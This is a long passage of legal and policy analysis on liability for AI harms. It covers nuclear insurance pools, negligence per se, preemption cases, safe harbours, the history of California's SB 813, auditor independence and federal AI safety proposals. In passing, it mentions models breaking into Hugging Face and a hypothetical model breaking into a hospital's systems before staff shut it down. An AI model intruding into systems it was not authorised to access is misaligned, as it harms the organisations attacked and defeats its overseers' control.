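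The scheme has never had to cover a catastrophe. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which the first layer easily covered. A disaster as costly as Fukushima would have exhausted the whole scheme. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of that disaster at ¥21.5 trillion. Even without the ¥8 trillion for dismantling the reactors, that was well over $100 billion, or about seven times what the American scheme would pay.

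Price–Anderson gives an individual owner a fairly weak reason to prevent harm to the public. In a $15.5 billion accident, the second layer would cost the owner of one reactor $158 million, about 1% of the total. The owner would also lose the plant, but that strong incentive exists without the act. The pool does, however, give every owner a reason to worry about safety at the others' plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect members' plants and press the weaker members to improve. The effects of these inspections, licensing and insurance on the industry's later safety record are hard to separate because every American plant has been subject to much the same mixture.

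A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. Five developers would have to pledge $3 billion each to match the second nuclear layer. A serious AI accident could also reduce the value of all five at once, just when they had to pay. But each would have a reason to want the others inspected, and developers understand one another's technology better than most regulators do. They would need a way to share what they found without revealing commercial secrets or breaking competition law.

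Nuclear licensing would be harder to apply to AI. A reactor is a large building and governments can track its fuel, but licensing a frontier model would give them no control over copies of its weights once those were published.

The original argument for the liability cap also applies less well to AI. In 1957 private companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors without a cap, but AI developers have raised enormous sums without one. Congress could therefore require AI developers to insure themselves and contribute to a shared fund without capping their liability in return.

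## How mandates and liability affect each other

The Oil Pollution Act linked mandates to liability by removing the cap on damages for tanker owners who broke a federal safety rule. Similar links are common. Proof that a company broke a rule can help a victim win in court, proof that it followed the rule can help the company defend itself, and a federal rule can sometimes block a lawsuit.

### Breaking a rule

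In most American states, breaking a safety law can by itself establish that a company failed to take reasonable care, which lawyers call negligence per se. The claimant has to show that the law was meant to prevent this kind of harm and to protect people like the claimant. In an English case from 1874, a shipowner ignored an order to keep sheep in pens, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost the case because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading.

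*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator had no protocol and a teenage user died by suicide, the family could use the violation to establish a presumption of negligence. The operator could rebut the presumption by showing that it had made reasonable efforts to comply, and the family would still have to show that a protocol would probably have prevented the death. A user whom the same chatbot tricked out of $5,000 could not use the violation to prove negligence, because the protocol requirement is not meant to prevent fraud.

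The same test makes California's SB 53 less useful to claimants with small losses. A developer that ignores its own published safety framework breaks SB 53, but the law is about catastrophes. After a loss as modest as Hugging Face's, OpenAI could argue that the legislature did not have this kind of harm in mind. After a catastrophe, the link between the violation and liability could matter a great deal, because damages for a billion-dollar disaster could be a thousand times the maximum fine under SB 53.

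The EU Product Liability Directive has a similar link in Article 10, under which courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. The directive's preamble includes products that lack legally required logging, so a court could presume a medical AI is defective if it lacks the logs the AI Act requires. But a claimant cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until they take effect in August 2028.

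### Following a rule

A company that followed every safety rule can usually still lose a lawsuit, partly because regulators write the rules for a whole industry, years before the accident. In 1978 a California jury awarded punitive damages against Ford after a rear-end collision set a Pinto on fire. The car met the federal fuel-system standard of its time, but that standard required only frontal crash tests.

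Compliance still helps the defence, since a jury may take it as a sign of care, and some states give it more weight. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the harm. A Michigan law barred most lawsuits over federally approved drugs for more than 25 years before the state repealed it in 2023.

Voluntary standards can also affect a negligence case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" in the United States, because courts may use them to decide what a reasonable developer would do. Its main example is the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. "Legal force" is slightly too strong, since a court can disregard the framework, but a developer that ignored it would probably have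 to explain why.

A court can find a company negligent even if it follows common industry practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 decision by Judge Learned Hand about tugboats that had no working radio receivers and so missed warnings of a storm. Most tugs did not carry receivers, but the owner was still liable because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save. Similarly, if every AI laboratory left its agents unmonitored overnight, a court could find all the laboratories negligent.

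### Records that a rule requires

A rule that requires companies to keep records can make liability work better. In the *Raine* case, the family's argument depends heavily on OpenAI's record of flagged messages. A company that fears lawsuits may prefer to keep fewer records, and a logging requirement removes that choice.

Incident reports are more difficult because a company must decide what to include. California exempts reports filed under SB 53 from its public records law, but a claimant can ordinarily demand the developer's copy during a lawsuit. The developer's lawyers will therefore want the report to admit as little as possible, which makes it less useful to the state.

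Aviation law partly solves this problem by barring claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a suit for damages, while generally letting them use the facts its investigators collect. An AI law could likewise keep a developer's analysis of an incident out of court but leave the logs available to victims. The company could then explain its mistakes to the regulator more freely, though victims would lose the use of any admission in the analysis.

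### When a federal rule blocks a lawsuit

Federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, including the negligence and product liability rules that state courts apply. Preemption is simple when a company cannot obey both laws, but harder when a federal rule gives the company a choice and a claimant says it chose badly. The Supreme Court has decided two such cases about cars.

In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord and sued Honda because the car had seat belts but no airbag. The federal standard required only a tenth of each manufacturer's 1987 cars to have a restraint that worked automatically, and manufacturers could choose between airbags and other devices. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked the suit by five votes to four. The Department of Transportation had wanted a gradual introduction and a mix of devices so that it could compare them,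 keep costs down and avoid a public backlash. A court decision that every car needed an airbag would have defeated that plan.

In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), by contrast, the Court unanimously allowed a similar suit. Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while wearing a lap-only belt in a rear aisle seat of a Mazda minivan. Relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal standard let manufacturers install either kind in that seat. The department had permitted lap belts mainly because shoulder belts in aisle seats seemed too expensive for the benefit, not because it wanted a mix of belts on the road. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote both opinions, reasoned that if a judgement about cost were enough to block a suit, almost every federal minimum would become a maximum.

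The question is therefore why the regulator left the choice open. Suppose Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act, and the Department of Homeland Security lets developers install either an automatic cutoff or a switch that staff operate. A developer chooses the manual switch. Its model breaks into a hospital's systems, and the developer's staff take six hours to stop it. The hospital sues, saying that an automatic cutoff would have stopped the model in two minutes.

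The outcome could depend as much on the department's published explanation of the rule as on the rule itself. If the department had wanted both kinds in use because nobody yet knew which was safer, or because a false alarm could cut off every customer at once, *Geier* would favour the developer. If it had simply thought automatic cutoffs too expensive to require, *Williamson* would favour the hospital.

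The hospital could more easily argue that the developer should have monitored the model, because the bill does not directly require monitoring. A decision not to regulate usually leaves state law in place. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court allowed a suit over a boat engine without a propeller guard, although the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it.

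A clause preserving lawsuits might not be enough to protect the hospital. The car safety statute had one, and the Court still blocked Geier's suit because it conflicted with the department's aims. If Congress wants the shutdown rule to be a minimum, it should expressly preserve claims that a company ought to have done more, even where the department gave the company a choice.

### Safe harbours

Preemption can end a lawsuit even if Congress never discussed doing so, whereas a safe harbour deliberately protects companies from some claims if they meet a stated standard. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has offered companies a defence to certain data-breach suits if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework.

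The argument for safe harbours is strongest where a government cannot or will not impose a rule, because companies might accept outside checks voluntarily if they benefit. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supported an early version of that bill because it would reward cooperation and early action, and make developers' legal position more predictable. With a safe harbour, a small company can also learn what is expected of it before it spends its money on lawyers.

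The main objection to a safe harbour is that companies would do no more than the standard requires. Suppose a developer discovers, after its model has passed, that a $3 million repair would prevent $10 million of expected harm. Without a safe harbour, and assuming victims would sue and win, making the repair saves the developer $7 million. With complete protection from liability, the repair costs it $3 million and saves it nothing. A certifier could require the repair if it knew about the flaw, but the developer has little reason to disclose it.

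Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, tries to limit this problem by protecting developers from liability only when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their AI to serve clients. The developer must publish the model's test results, its known limitations and the main instructions that govern its behaviour. It gets no protection if it was reckless or committed deliberate misconduct. The professional remains responsible to the client.

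That division of liability makes sense if the professional can catch the errors. The radiologists in Thomas Dratsch's experiment often could not, even with years of experience. The act also makes immunity depend on disclosure rather than safety, so a developer could publish a mediocre error rate, never improve it and keep its immunity. The patient could still sue the doctor, who has no way to retrain the model.

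### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California's SB 813 originally offered much broader protection from liability in exchange for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the version of March 2025, under which the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered companies that deployed the AI as well as its developers. In the committee's example, a company puts self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious safety problems, and one kills a pedestrian. If the AI had been certified, the pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

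The committee worried that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards, and that developers would settle for a "check-the-box" approach. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such claims, argued that a safe harbour was unnecessary because a company could already tell a jury that it had followed a good standard. They also said that victims should not lose their rights because a certifier had set a bad one. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

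In response, the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May version, in which certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and victims could rebut it with evidence. In the repair example, if victims could do so in 40% of cases, the repair would save the developer $4 million in expected damages and still be worth its $3 million cost. If they succeeded in only 20%, the repair would cost the developer more than it saved.

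By January 2026, the bill summary in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer mentioned the liability protection. TechNet, an industry group that had also opposed the version with full protection, now complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives". Later drafts would have set up a state commission to write two levels of AI safety standard, but the final law dropped the commission too.

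Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which contains no safe harbour. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company can therefore cite a good audit in its defence, but a claimant can point out what the auditor missed.

The law gives companies limited protection by not creating liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard. A claimant therefore probably cannot use such a failure to establish negligence per se, but can still present it as evidence of carelessness or sue over something no standard covers.

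| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which victims can rebut |
| Signed law, September 2026 | Evidence for the court to weigh |

Participation is also voluntary under the law, so no company has to hire an independent verification organisation, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a state agency has another year to decide how auditors can qualify as these organisations. California's November report recommended compulsory testing, which would need another law.

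Even a voluntary audit could become hard to refuse, because if most large developers hire state-designated auditors, a jury may ask why the defendant did not. BSA, which represents software companies, reasonably objected in August that the bill might create an expectation that companies need such an auditor, and might favour particular testing methods before anyone knows which are best.

### Who checks the checker

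The signed law lets a verification organisation accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result and the organisation remains independent of the company. But a company that chooses its own verifier can still switch to a lenient one the next year.

There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. Smoke is easier to measure than the risk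 from a frontier model, so an AI auditor would probably have even more room to be lenient.

Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for AI evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Randomly assigning auditors to companies would be harder because few organisations can assess a frontier model. A state might have three qualified auditors and five companies to audit. But the state could at least require companies to give it a reason before dismissing an auditor.

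### Private governance

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published while he was a fellow at Fathom, makes the most developed case for linking private oversight to a safe harbour. Ball proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to set standards for AI developers and check that they meet them. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would be protected from tort claims over harm their users caused by misusing their models.

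The proposal rests on four main claims:

1. AI changes too quickly for an ordinary agency to write good rules for it.
2. Several competing bodies can try different methods, and governments can see which work.
3. Developers will accept a stricter standard of care if they get legal protection in return.
4. Government supervision can stop the bodies from competing by being lenient.

The claim about speed is persuasive, given how long Europe has waited for its AI standards. Ball also wants the bodies to oversee whole companies, including models used only internally, which would avoid many of the problems with thresholds based on computing power. The bodies could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

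His safe harbour is narrower than the one in the first SB 813. It would not have protected OpenAI in July 2026, because nobody had misused the models that broke into Hugging Face. It would also leave claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws in place. But if a terrorist used a certified model to build a weapon, the victims could not recover damages from the developer, and the terrorist would probably be unable to pay them.

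Most of the Californian objections apply here too, and supervision is the weakest part of the argument. A government that lacks the expertise to write technical rules may also struggle to tell a good private regulator from a lax one. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. One useful safeguard would be to withdraw protection from every company that a failed certifier had approved, which would give companies a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier. Another would be to give certified developers only a presumption of reasonable care, so that developers would still have some reason to seek certification and victims could still win by rebutting the presumption.

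### The Senate draft

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a federal law that would combine several of these links. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported its main parts:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
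- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering a "duty of care" and letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps. The term comes from negligence law, but it was not clear that victims could sue for a breach. If the secretary alone could enforce the duty, it would be a management-based rule despite its name.

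The effect on victims would then depend on which state laws the bill displaced, and a small difference in wording can decide this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ban on differing state "requirements" for medical devices blocked a patient's suit over a burst heart catheter, because a jury verdict also imposes a requirement. The boating statute in *Sprietsma* displaced any state "law or regulation", but the Court held that this wording did not block lawsuits. If the Senate bill displaced state tort law and gave victims no federal claim in its place, people injured in an AI catastrophe could be worse off than they are now.

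*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the senators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards that states could exceed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House draft from June would also have overridden state AI laws, but only for three years. A time limit reduces the damage if Congress gets the federal rule wrong.

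By the end of September, the Senate talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published a separate framework that gave the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

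The Democrats then won both chambers, and by late November their senators were debating how to act quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, wants to require independent evaluation and make developers liable (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). His plan would use outside checks to strengthen liability, whereas the first version of SB 813 would have used them to replace it.

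### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments instead. AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, the day the Senate standstill became public. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

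The accord sets no fine for missing the deadline, gives the government no power to block a model, and does not protect the companies from lawsuits. It could still affect them in court. A company that falsely says in public that an outside auditor checks its controls risks a claim for deceiving customers or investors. And if only five of the six companies hire auditors, anyone injured by the sixth company's model can ask a jury whether a careful developer would have hired one.
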